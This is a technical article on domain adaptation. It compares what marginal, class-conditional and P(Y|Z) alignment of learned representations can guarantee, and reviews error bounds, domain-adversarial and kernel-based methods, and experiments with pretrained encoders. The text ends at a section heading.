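# Marginal and conditional alignment of learned representations under distribution shift: what each can guarantee

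## The distributions that can be matched across domains

In domain adaptation, a model learns from data drawn from one distribution and must work on data drawn from another. For example, a hospital group may train a classifier on scans from a few sites and use it at a new one, where staff collect and process scans differently. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a deep learning model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The model's performance differed significantly across 11 clinics in Thailand. Possible causes included lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of the drops that widen the pupil.

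A common remedy is to train the model so that its features move towards the same distribution in the old setting and the new one, in the hope that a classifier built on them will work in the new setting too. This can mean matching the distribution of features over all patients taken together, or matching it separately among the sick and among the healthy. It can also mean matching the distribution of the diagnosis given the features, so that a given feature value means the same chance of disease in both settings. One of these conditions can hold while the others fail.

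### Domains, errors and available data

A *domain* is a joint distribution over an input X and a label Y. The *source domain* P_S supplies labelled training data, and the *target domain* P_T is the one on which the model must perform. The model has two parts. An *encoder* g computes a *representation* Z = g(X), and a *classifier* h turns the representation into a predicted label h(Z). Since h receives only Z, two inputs with the same representation always get the same prediction. The source and target errors are the probabilities of a wrong label:

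ε_S = P_S(h(g(X)) ≠ Y)  and  ε_T = P_T(h(g(X)) ≠ Y).

Source labels make the source error ε_S easy to estimate. The target error matters more, but nobody can estimate it directly without target labels, even to choose between two trained models. The classic bound on target error includes the *optimal joint error* λ, the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the chosen class can reach. Computing λ also requires target labels.

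*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) classifies learning problems by the data available to the learner. The table below uses the same classification and adds the distributions that can be estimated from those data for a fixed encoder.

| Setting | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | What one can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-source unsupervised domain adaptation | One source | Target inputs | P(Z, Y) in the source; P(Z) in the target |
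| Multi-source unsupervised domain adaptation | Several sources | Target inputs | P(Z, Y) in each source; P(Z) in the target |
| Domain generalization | Several sources | None | P(Z, Y) in each source; nothing in the target |
| Transfer learning | Target | Sources | P(Z) in each source; P(Z, Y) in the target |

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) makes the same distinctions based on the target data available. Transfer learning uses labelled target data, domain adaptation uses unlabelled target data, and domain generalization uses none. In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, however, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat "domain adaptation" and "domain generalization" as interchangeable because they judge both by performance on a new domain.

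Matching P(Z) between source and target requires target inputs but not target labels, so it is possible in single-source adaptation but not in domain generalization. Matching P(Z|Y) between source and target requires labels in both domains. Some methods replace the missing target labels with *pseudo-labels*, which are the model's own predictions. With several labelled sources, one can instead match P(Z|Y) among the sources, without target data, and hope that the match extends to the target.

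### How the inputs can shift

Unlabelled target data settle very little without further assumptions. As Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, point out, infinitely many joint distributions of X and Y fit any one observed distribution of X. A pile of unlabelled retina photographs is compatible with every way of assigning diagnoses to them. Something has to tie the target to the source, and most of the standard assumptions come from writing the joint distribution in two ways:

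P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

Each assumption fixes one factor and lets another change. In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes between domains while P(Y|X) stays the same. A clinic with older patients sees more damaged retinas, but a given photograph indicates the same chance of disease as it would anywhere else. In *label shift*, also called prior shift or target shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. The disease is more common at one clinic, but diseased eyes look the same at both clinics. In *conditional shift*, P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same, as when a dim room darkens the photographs of sick and healthy patients. If P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change, the shift is called generalized target shift. *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023) adds concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), and so has a named shift for each of the four factors.

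Ng and colleagues interpret three of these causally. Covariate shift corresponds to changes only in the causes of the label, label shift to changes in the label itself, and conditional shift to changes in the label's effects.

Covariate shift and label shift are much easier to repair than conditional shift. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that neither requires labelled data from both domains. Repairing covariate shift does ordinarily require *overlap*, meaning that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source, since source data contain no evidence about P(Y|X) at inputs that never occur there. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) calls conditional shift ill-posed in general, because source data and target inputs do not determine the target's P(X|Y) without further constraints.

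Unfortunately, conditional shift is also what the clinics' lighting and cameras produce. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, say bluntly that label shift fails in most practical applications. Their example is transfer from synthetic to real images, where the two sets of inputs do not even intersect. They therefore move the assumption from the input to the representation. *Generalized label shift* holds for Z = g(X) if

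P_S(Z|Y=y) = P_T(Z|Y=y) for every class y,

while P(Y) may differ. Handwritten digits from two collections may have very different pixels, but if Z describes the contour of the digit, a seven from one collection may look much like a seven from the other.

Wu and colleagues work with a version for several sources. *Conditionally invariant components* are features that help predict the label and have the same class-conditional distribution in all source domains and the target. They must help predict the label because a constant encoder, which maps every input to the same point, trivially satisfies generalized label shift but is useless for prediction.

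An encoder g always preserves one of the two classic assumptions. If P(X|Y) is the same in both domains, then so is P(Z|Y), because g applies the same function to the same distribution. But g may not preserve the covariate shift assumption, that P(Y|X) is the same in both domains. Suppose g maps two inputs, a and b, to one point z, where a always has label 1 and b always has label 0. If the source contains a and b equally often and the target contains them in the ratio 1 to 9, then P(Y=1|Z=z) is 0.5 in the source and 0.1 in the target. P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, so the shift was harmless until the encoder merged inputs whose relative frequencies differ.

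### Two factorizations and what follows from them

The same two ways of writing the joint distribution apply to the representation:

P(Z, Y) = P(Z) P(Y|Z) = P(Y) P(Z|Y).

Four distributions appear on the right, and each may or may not match between source and target. *Marginal alignment* means that P(Z) is the same in both. *Class-conditional alignment* means that P(Z|Y=y) is the same in both for every class y, which is the condition in generalized label shift. *Alignment of P(Y|Z)* means that a given representation implies the same label probabilities in both. The encoder g cannot change the fourth distribution, P(Y), which is how common each class is, because g acts only on inputs.

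If P(Y) and P(Z|Y) both match, so does their product, the joint distribution P(Z, Y), and everything computed from it, including P(Z) and P(Y|Z). The joint distribution also matches if P(Z) and P(Y|Z) both match. In either case, every classifier h has equal source and target error, since its error in each domain depends only on the joint distribution of Z and Y.

Matching the marginal distribution of a representation across domains does not guarantee that its class-conditional distributions match. Suppose the label Y is binary with balanced classes, and the feature Z equals Y in the source and 1 − Y in the target. Half the examples have Z = 1 in each domain, so the marginals are identical, but P(Z=1|Y=1) is 1 in the source and 0 in the target.

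Something close to this could happen in the clinics. Let Z indicate whether a photograph is bright. Wang and Veitch suggest that staff may leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, which would link brightness to disease. If a second clinic had the opposite habit but the same proportion of bright photographs, comparing brightness between the two would show no difference. The classifier h(z) = z, which makes no errors in the source, would be wrong on every target example.

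Wu and colleagues call a feature *label-flipping* when its correlation with the label has opposite signs in source and target, as it does here. The class proportions also match here, so P(Z) and P(Y) together do not determine the joint distribution P(Z, Y).

In two more binary examples, one of the conditionals matches. In the first, Z agrees with Y nine times out of ten in both domains, but the share of positive labels falls from 0.5 to 0.2. In the second, P(Y=1|Z=1) = 0.9 and P(Y=1|Z=0) = 0.1 in both domains, but the share of examples with Z = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Each cell gives the source value, then the target value.

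| Example | P(Y=1) | P(Z=1) | P(Z=1 given Y=1) | P(Y=1 given Z=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped feature | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Same P(Z\|Y), new class proportions | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.26 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.69 |
| Same P(Y\|Z), new mix of features | 0.5, 0.74 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.97 | 0.9, 0.9 |

With new class proportions, class-conditional alignment is perfect and both the marginal and P(Y|Z) have moved. The reason is that P(Z) is a mixture of the class-conditional distributions, with the class proportions as its weights. Write π_S and π_T for the shares of positives. If both domains share the class-conditional distributions, subtracting one mixture from the other gives

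P_S(z) − P_T(z) = (π_S − π_T) [P(z|Y=1) − P(z|Y=0)].

This difference is zero for every z if and only if the class proportions match across domains or Z has the same distribution in both classes. In the second case, Z carries no information about the label. So for a useful representation with two classes and class-conditional alignment, marginal alignment is equivalent to equal class proportions across domains.

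In this example, the *class weights* w_y = P_T(Y=y) / P_S(Y=y) account for the change in P(Z=1) between domains. They are the ratios of target to source class proportions, here 0.4 for positives and 1.6 for negatives. Reweighting the source examples by them changes the source value of P(Z=1) to 0.4 × 0.45 + 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.26, the target value. Tachet des Combes and colleagues base their method on this identity.

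The same mathematics applies to algorithmic fairness, with demographic groups in place of domains. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) consider a fixed encoder when the class proportions within each group change but each group's P(X|Y) does not. Class-conditional alignment between the groups survives this change, but marginal alignment may not, because each group's marginal distribution is a mixture of its class-conditional distributions, weighted by the class proportions. Whether the marginals match therefore depends partly on the population in which they are measured.

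Their experiments also show that training a model to match one distribution can leave the other unmatched. They measured alignment with probes, small models that predict a person's group from Z, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the Dutch dataset, one of their tabular benchmarks, an ordinary model scored 0.77 both overall and within classes. Training for marginal alignment cut the overall score to 0.52 but left the score within classes at 0.79. Training for class-conditional alignment cut the score within classes to 0.56 and the overall score to 0.68.

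Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, put all these relations into one equation. Let D be the domain an example comes from. The mutual information I(D; Z) measures how much Z reveals about the domain, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent, which is marginal alignment. In the same way I(D; Z|Y) is zero under class-conditional alignment, I(D; Y|Z) is zero when P(Y|Z) is aligned, and I(D; Y) is zero when the class proportions agree. The chain rule of mutual information breaks up I(D; Z, Y), the total mismatch, in two ways, one for each factorization:

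I(D; Z|Y) + I(D; Y) = I(D; Z) + I(D; Y|Z).

No term can be negative. If the class proportions match across domains, I(D; Y) is zero, and class-conditional alignment holds exactly when marginal alignment and alignment of P(Y|Z) both hold. If the proportions differ, the right-hand side is at least I(D; Y), which is positive and which no encoder can reduce, so a representation can align P(Z) or P(Y|Z) but not both.

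In the example with new class proportions, I(D; Y) is about 0.073 bits if the two domains are equally likely. Class-conditional alignment makes the other term on the left zero, so the right-hand side is also about 0.073 bits. Mismatch in the marginal accounts for about 0.045 bits of this, and mismatch in P(Y|Z) for about 0.028. A different encoder could shift mismatch from one term to the other, but could not bring their sum below I(D; Y).

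### Two meanings of "conditional alignment"

The literature uses "conditional alignment" for matching either P(Z|Y) or P(Y|Z). In *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021) define it as aligning P(Y|Z), the distribution of the label given the representation. This suits their analysis, which follows the first factorization and divides the mismatch between source and target into a part for P(Z) and a part for P(Y|Z). Tachet des Combes and colleagues use "conditional distribution matching" in their title to refer to P(Z|Y). Other authors avoid the ambiguity by using their own terms.

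| Distribution matched | Name used here | Wang and Veitch | Federici and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Z) | Marginal alignment | Marginal distribution invariance | Independence |
| P(Z\|Y) | Class-conditional alignment | Conditional distribution invariance | Separation |
| P(Y\|Z) | Alignment of P(Y\|Z) | Sufficiency invariance | Sufficiency |

From here on, "conditional alignment" without qualification means class-conditional alignment, the matching of P(Z|Y).

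Some statements about conditional alignment hold whether the conditional is P(Y|Z) or P(Z|Y). Nguyen and colleagues observe that with a single source and no target labels, it is often possible to align only the marginal. They are referring to P(Y|Z), but the remark also applies to P(Z|Y), because estimating either one in the target requires target labels. Other results hold for only one of the two. For example, a guarantee for representations with a stable P(Y|Z) does not cover the example with new class proportions, where P(Z|Y) stays the same but P(Y=1|Z=1) drops from 0.9 to 0.69.

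A recent derivation goes wrong at this point. In *Global Variational Inference Enhanced Robust Domain Adaptation*, Luo, Hu and Chen (2025) propose aligning the domains class by class and support the method with a lemma stating that if the conditional divergence between source and target goes to zero, so does the marginal divergence. They define the conditional divergence on P(Y|X), but in the proof they replace it with a divergence on P(X|Y), arguing that practitioners usually approximate one by the other. They then set P_S(X|Y) equal to P_T(X|Y), integrate both sides over the labels, and conclude that the joint distributions agree and therefore the marginals do too. They justify the last step on the grounds that both domains have the same label space.

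A shared label space means that the same classes exist in both domains, not that they are equally common. P(x) is the sum of P(x|y) P(y) over y, so integrating P(x|y) over y without the weights P(y) does not produce it. When the class proportions change, the unweighted sum of P(Z=1|Y=y) over the two classes is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 in both domains, but the actual probabilities of Z = 1 are 0.5 and 0.26. The step from matched P(X|Y) to matched marginals needs only one more premise, equal class proportions (P_S(Y) = P_T(Y)), which Luo and colleagues do not state.

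Even under the premise, the lemma fails for P(Y|X), the distribution on which the paper defines the divergence. For example, a feature might have three values that imply a positive label with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose these values occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in the source and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the target. Half the labels are then positive in each domain and the label probabilities given the feature are identical, but the feature's marginal distributions are far apart.

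If two domains differ in their class proportions, an encoder that matches P(Z|Y) perfectly and separates two classes must leave a gap between the marginals P(Z). If a method that aligns class by class adds a training penalty that closes this gap, the penalty must either worsen the match within classes or remove information about the label from Z.

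## Matching the marginal distribution: the error bound and the methods

Matching P(Z) needs no target labels, and a theorem gives some reason to hope that it will help in the target domain. The theorem bounds the target error by the sum of the source error, a divergence between the domains, and the optimal joint error λ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published it in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2007) and revised it in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010).

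### The bound and its proof

Take a fixed encoder g, binary labels and a class H of classifiers on Z, such as all linear classifiers. Write ε_S(h, h′) for the probability that two classifiers h and h′ disagree on a source example, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same probability in the target. The divergence is twice the largest change in disagreement between the domains:

d(S, T) = 2 max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|, over all h and h′ in H.

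The 2010 paper calls this the HΔH-divergence. For every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that attains the optimal joint error, so that λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). If h gets a target example wrong, then either h* also gets it wrong or the two disagree. Hence

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).

By the definition of the divergence, h and h* disagree almost as often in the source as in the target:

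ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d(S, T).

In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong:

ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Substituting each inequality into the one before it gives the bound. The argument uses only the definition of the divergence and the triangle inequality for classification error.

The 2007 version used a simpler divergence, based on how often a single classifier outputs 1 in each domain. But its proof applies that divergence to the set of points where two classifiers disagree, and H may contain no classifier that outputs 1 exactly on this set. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose Z consists of two binary features, z₁ and z₂, each equal to 1 half the time. They always agree in the source and always differ in the target, and the label is z₁ in both domains. H contains only the rules "predict z₁", "predict z₂" and their opposites.

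Every rule in H outputs 1 half the time in both domains, so the 2007 divergence is zero. The optimal joint error is also zero, because "predict z₁" is always right. But "predict z₂" is always right in the source and always wrong in the target, which contradicts the 2007 bound. The 2010 divergence reflects this failure because the two rules never disagree in the source and always disagree in the target, which makes ½ d(S, T) = 1.

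### Measuring the divergence without labels

Total variation is another measure of the gap between the domains, which compares P_S(Z) and P_T(Z) on every measurable set. Ben-David and colleagues argue against it because it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences on sets that are unrelated to the errors of classifiers in H.

A divergence based on classifiers is much easier to estimate. Label every source representation 0 and every target representation 1, and train a classifier q to tell them apart. With equally many examples from each domain, its error is

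e = ½ [P_S(q = 1) + P_T(q = 0)] = ½ [1 − (P_T(q = 1) − P_S(q = 1))].

The two probabilities therefore differ by 1 − 2e, and twice that difference, 2(1 − 2e), estimates the 2007 divergence. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates the domains perfectly. For the 2010 divergence, q must range over the disagreements between pairs of classifiers in H. When H contains linear classifiers, a small network with two hidden threshold units can represent any such disagreement.

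Finding the classifier with the smallest error is computationally intractable for most useful classes, so people train one with a smooth loss instead. The distance computed from its error, the *proxy A-distance*, tends to be too low because a better domain classifier might exist.

Ben-David and colleagues tried this in 2007 on part-of-speech tagging, with financial news as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. They compared the original features, a random projection to 200 dimensions, and structural correspondence learning, which represents words by how they co-occur with features common in both domains.

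| Representation | Source training loss | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

On the original features, a domain classifier was wrong only about 5% of the time. The random projection made the domains hard to distinguish but also destroyed much of the information about the labels. Structural correspondence learning kept both the training loss and the distance between domains low, and had the lowest target error.

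The table leaves out the optimal joint error, λ. In *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, Feng and Tian (2024) point out that estimating λ, unlike estimating the divergence, requires labels. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) say that methods for learning invariant features minimize the first two terms of the bound. These methods do not measure λ, although it also depends on the encoder.

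The bound is also loose. Feng and Tian note that it overshoots even when the domains are identical. If the best classifier has error e, then λ is 2e and the bound on that classifier's error is 3e. The version for finite samples adds a term that depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 128 features, with 10,000 unlabelled examples from each domain and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 2, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a million examples from each domain, it is still about 0.25. The theorem also assumes that the encoder is fixed before the samples are drawn, whereas the methods below train the encoder on those samples. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding what a training loss should contain than for guaranteeing a particular model's error.

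### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, made the domain classifier part of the training procedure. Their network, DANN, consists of an encoder g, a label classifier h and a domain discriminator q, which receives a representation and outputs the probability that it came from the target. Each training step works as follows:

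1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled target examples.
2. The label classifier predicts the labels of the source examples. Comparing its predictions with the true labels gives the label loss L_y.
3. The discriminator predicts the domain of every example in both batches, which gives the domain loss L_d.
4. The label classifier's parameters move so as to reduce L_y, and the discriminator's so as to reduce L_d. The encoder's parameters move so as to reduce L_y − αL_d, where α sets the strength of the alignment.

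The encoder therefore learns features that help the label classifier and hinder the discriminator. With learning rate η, the update of its parameters θ is

θ ← θ − η (∂L_y/∂θ − α ∂L_d/∂θ).

The minus sign in front of α is awkward for standard software, which minimizes a single loss for all parameters. Ganin and colleagues solve this with a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes an earlier version that multiplies the gradient by −α. Without the reversal, the encoder would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart. After training, only the encoder and the label classifier are used.

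If the discriminator can represent any function and the domains contribute equally many examples, the smallest average domain loss it can reach is log 2 − I(D; Z), where I(D; Z) is the information that Z carries about the domain. Raising this minimum therefore means lowering I(D; Z), which is zero under marginal alignment.

Real discriminators are less capable. A loss close to log 2 may mean that the marginals match, or only that the discriminator is too weak or has not trained long enough. Ganin and colleagues recommend a discriminator that can represent at least every function the label classifier can. The example with z₁ and z₂ suggests that it should be able to represent more functions than that, because the domains in that example differ only in whether the two features agree.

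Ganin and colleagues first tested the method on two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class. The source had 150 labelled points in each moon, and the target was a fresh, unlabelled sample rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source correctly but misclassified part of the target. DANN, with the same architecture, classified both perfectly, and its hidden layer spread the target points evenly among the source points.

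### Distances that need no discriminator, and one that does

Adversarial training has the drawback that two networks pull against each other, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as expensive and often unstable. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) avoids this with a distance that one can compute directly from two samples. It maps each representation to a much longer vector of features φ(z) and compares the averages. For n source representations s_i and m target representations t_j,

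MMD² = ‖(1/n) Σ φ(s_i) − (1/m) Σ φ(t_j)‖².

If φ(z) were simply z, this would compare only the means. Richer features also capture differences in spread and shape. Nobody has to compute φ, because expanding the square leaves only inner products k(a, b) = φ(a)·φ(b):

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t).

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²) with width σ, for which the distance between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Two representations that lie 10σ apart have a kernel value of e⁻⁵⁰, so the gradient that would move them together is almost zero. Many implementations therefore combine several widths. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) describes one such method, Deep Adaptation Networks, which applies a multi-kernel MMD to three layers of a network.

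CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares only the first two moments. With means m_S and m_T and covariance matrices C_S and C_T, the loss is, up to constant factors,

L = ‖m_S − m_T‖² + ‖C_S − C_T‖²,

where the second term sums the squared differences between matrix entries. Some versions leave out the means. CORAL is cheap, but it can be zero for very different distributions. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the source and follows a standard normal distribution in the target. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, yet 38% of target values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where the source has none.

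The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. An equivalent formula is

W(P_S, P_T) = max { E_S[f(Z)] − E_T[f(Z)] }, over functions f whose slope never exceeds 1.

In practice, f is a second network, and training alternates between it and the encoder as in DANN. The Wasserstein distance's advantage over an ideal discriminator is clearest when the domains do not overlap. If all source representations sit at one point and all target representations at another, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two points, which shrinks as they move closer. I(D; Z) stays at log 2 until the points meet, so it provides no gradient for training the encoder.

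### KL-guided adaptation

Nguyen and colleagues derive a training loss from a different bound, which covers any number of classes. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL[p ‖ q], the average of log(p/q) over draws from p. Let L_S and L_T be the average log loss of a classifier in each domain, and suppose the loss on a single example never exceeds M. Their Proposition 1 states that

L_T ≤ L_S + (M/√2) √(KL[P_T(Z) ‖ P_S(Z)] + E_T KL[P_T(Y|Z) ‖ P_S(Y|Z)]),

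where E_T averages over target representations. The first term under the root is the mismatch in P(Z), and the second is the mismatch in P(Y|Z).

The proof starts from the difference L_T − L_S, which is the loss at each pair (z, y) times the change in that pair's probability, summed over all pairs. Since the loss lies between 0 and M, the difference is at most M times the total variation between the two joint distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence, and the chain rule splits the KL divergence between the joint distributions into the two terms.

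This bound can also be loose. In the earlier example, a binary feature agrees with the label nine times out of ten in both domains, while the share of positives falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The mismatch in P(Z) is about 0.120 and the mismatch in P(Y|Z) about 0.073. A classifier that uses the source probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has M = 2.3, so the bound on the increase in its loss is 0.71. Its loss does not rise, however, because the feature agrees with the label equally often in both domains.

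Under further assumptions, which the next section examines, Nguyen and colleagues cap the mismatch in P(Y|Z) at a level that does not depend on the encoder. They then train the network to minimize

L_S + β KL[P_T(Z) ‖ P_S(Z)].

To estimate the KL term, one needs the densities of the representation in both domains. Nguyen and colleagues obtain them from a probabilistic encoder, which maps each input x to a normal distribution p(z|x) with its own mean and variances. The density of the source representation is then approximately the average of these normal distributions over a batch of B source inputs:

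P_S(z) ≈ (1/B) Σ p(z|x_i).

The method estimates P_T(z) from a target batch in the same way. It then draws one z from the distribution of each target input and averages log P_T(z) − log P_S(z) over the batch. This requires no discriminator or kernels. The estimate has some bias in small batches, partly because each target z comes from one of the distributions that make up the estimate of P_T. When the target was handwritten digits rotated by 45 degrees, accuracy was about 93% for batches of 64, 128 and 256, but 89.5% for batches of 32.

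The direction of the divergence also matters. KL[P_T(Z) ‖ P_S(Z)], which Nguyen and colleagues call the reverse KL, is very large if target representations fall where the source has almost none. The classifier has had almost no training there, so it makes sense to penalize this. The reverse KL is much smaller if the target just leaves part of the source's distribution empty. For example, if the source representations are split evenly between two clusters and all target representations lie in the first, the reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69, while the forward KL, KL[P_S(Z) ‖ P_T(Z)], is infinite.

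Nguyen and colleagues give the example of classifying buildings, with source photographs from cities and remote areas and target photographs only from the cities of another country. The target images should resemble the urban part of the source, and forcing them to cover the rural part too could merge features that the classifier needs. Reverse KL gives only a small penalty when the target covers just part of the source, though the penalty is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

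The experiments, from 2021 and 2022, compare this method with the other marginal ones. Rotated MNIST splits 70,000 images of handwritten digits into six domains, rotated by 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15. The upright digits are the source, and each of the other five domains is a target in turn. VisDA17 has more than 280,000 images of 12 kinds of objects, with renderings of 3D models as the source and real images as the target. PACS has four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), which form 12 source–target pairs. The models were trained on 80% of the source data and 80% of the target inputs, then tested on the remaining target data. Neither training nor validation used target labels.

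| Method | Rotated MNIST, average | Rotated MNIST, 45° | VisDA17 | PACS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.4% | 53.9% | 39.1% | 60.6% |
| CORAL | 58.7% | 56.0% | 39.5% | 56.3% |
| DANN | 61.3% | 68.7% | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| Wasserstein | 64.6% | 64.1% | 38.9% | 57.4% |
| MMD | 68.6% | 73.6% | 62.8% | 66.3% |
| KL-guided | 86.4% | 93.4% | 70.6% | 69.1% |

The probabilistic encoder does not explain the gain, since it reached only 56.7% on Rotated MNIST without alignment. The reported results also include a small forward KL term. Without that term, accuracy was 83.5% on Rotated MNIST and 67.8% on VisDA17, still well above the other methods. However, neither figure isolates the benefit of partial coverage, and there is little reason to want partial coverage on Rotated MNIST because every domain contains the same ten digits.

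Rotated MNIST also suits marginal matching because rotation leaves the labels unchanged and barely affects the class proportions. Even so, DANN did worse than no adaptation at 60 and 75 degrees. On PACS, with sketches as the source and photographs as the target, the KL-guided method scored 39.1%, compared with 49.3% without adaptation.

### Marginal matching on pretrained encoders

Many practitioners now start from a large pretrained encoder, whose features may already be similar across domains. *PAS* (2026), a method for predicting target accuracy before adaptation, cites evidence that the best pretraining, with no access to the target, can outperform the best adaptation methods. Recent studies therefore often freeze the encoder and test whether aligning its output still helps.

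In digital pathology, very simple corrections can help a great deal. Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026), in *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*, graded images of tissue with stains that reveal particular proteins. They used two frozen encoders, UNI and Virchow2, and trained a linear classifier on one hospital's images for use on another's. Their best correction of the features rescales each one separately, so that its mean m and standard deviation s in the source match those in the target:

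z′ = (z − m_S) × s_T/s_S + m_T.

The classifier then trains on the corrected source features with their original labels. If a feature is normally distributed in both domains, the correction reduces the Wasserstein distance between its two distributions to zero, because the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is (m_S − m_T)² + (s_S − s_T)².

Lee and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights the three grades equally. With UNI features, macro-F1 averaged 0.566 without correction and 0.686 with rescaling. Shifting the means alone raised it to 0.677, so the simplest step produced most of the gain. CORAL raised it only to 0.605. The three corrections ranked in the same order with Virchow2.

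A likely reason is the amount of data. UNI produces 1,024 features, so rescaling estimates 2,048 numbers in each domain, while a full covariance matrix has more than 500,000 distinct entries. Despite the average, rescaling lowered the score in two of the six UNI transfers, for example from 0.564 to 0.533 on one with only 15 target patients.

The gains were much smaller in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), which classified 5,036 gastric tissue slides from five Korean hospitals as malignant or normal, testing on each hospital in turn. Subtracting each hospital's mean feature vector raised the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant slide above a random normal one, from 0.820 to 0.827. The gain was not statistically significant (P = 0.10), and performance fell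 at one hospital. The share of malignant slides ranged from 29% to 49% across hospitals, so subtracting the means probably also removed differences due to malignancy rates, not just differences in how the hospitals prepared and scanned tissue.

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, 2026) found that the benefit of domain adaptation depends on what the encoder has already learned. They trained a small adapter on top of frozen text encoders to classify product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and tested it on film reviews and financial news. On film reviews, DANN, MMD and their combination changed macro-F1 by between −0.020 and +0.003. The changes on financial news varied much more.

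| Frozen encoder | No adaptation | DANN | MMD | DANN and MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.389 | 0.442 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 4 billion parameters | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.728 | 0.665 |
| FinBERT, pretrained on financial text | 0.902 | 0.796 | 0.923 | 0.891 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen encoder gained the most, but its score before adaptation was very low, at 0.309. Labelling every financial sentence negative would score 0.28, so the unadapted classifier may have been giving nearly all of them the same label. Alignment could fix that by moving the target features back across the decision boundary.

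FinBERT already did well, and DANN made it worse. Tran and colleagues suggest that the adapter suppressed finance-specific features that were useful for the task. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes the same risk more generally, noting that suppressing variation between domains can distort useful structure in the features. The evidence from FinBERT is weak, however, because the financial test set has only 93 sentences and each figure in the table comes from a single run. The alignment losses also used those sentences, without their labels.

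A lower divergence is easier to demonstrate than a lower target error. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) adds an adapter with a gradient reversal layer to pretrained pathology encoders and reports that a classifier then identifies the hospital less accurately. This improves the divergence term in the bound, but it helps on new patients only if the source error and λ stay low. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) fine-tunes the encoder itself and replaces ordinary MMD with a local version that aligns the domains class by class.

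## Why matched marginals and a low source error are not enough

Marginal alignment does not measure the optimal joint error λ, so an encoder can reduce both the source error and the divergence to zero while the classifier is still wrong on every target example.

A low divergence alone does not guarantee a low target error. Zhao and colleagues start with a constant encoder, which maps every input to the same point. The marginals then match exactly for any pair of domains, so every kernel or transport distance between them is zero and no discriminator can separate them. But the classifier has to give every input the same label, so with two balanced classes it is wrong half the time in both domains. Training would rule out this encoder because its source error is high, so Zhao and colleagues construct a second example in which the source error is also zero.

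### An encoder that aligns the domains and reverses the labels

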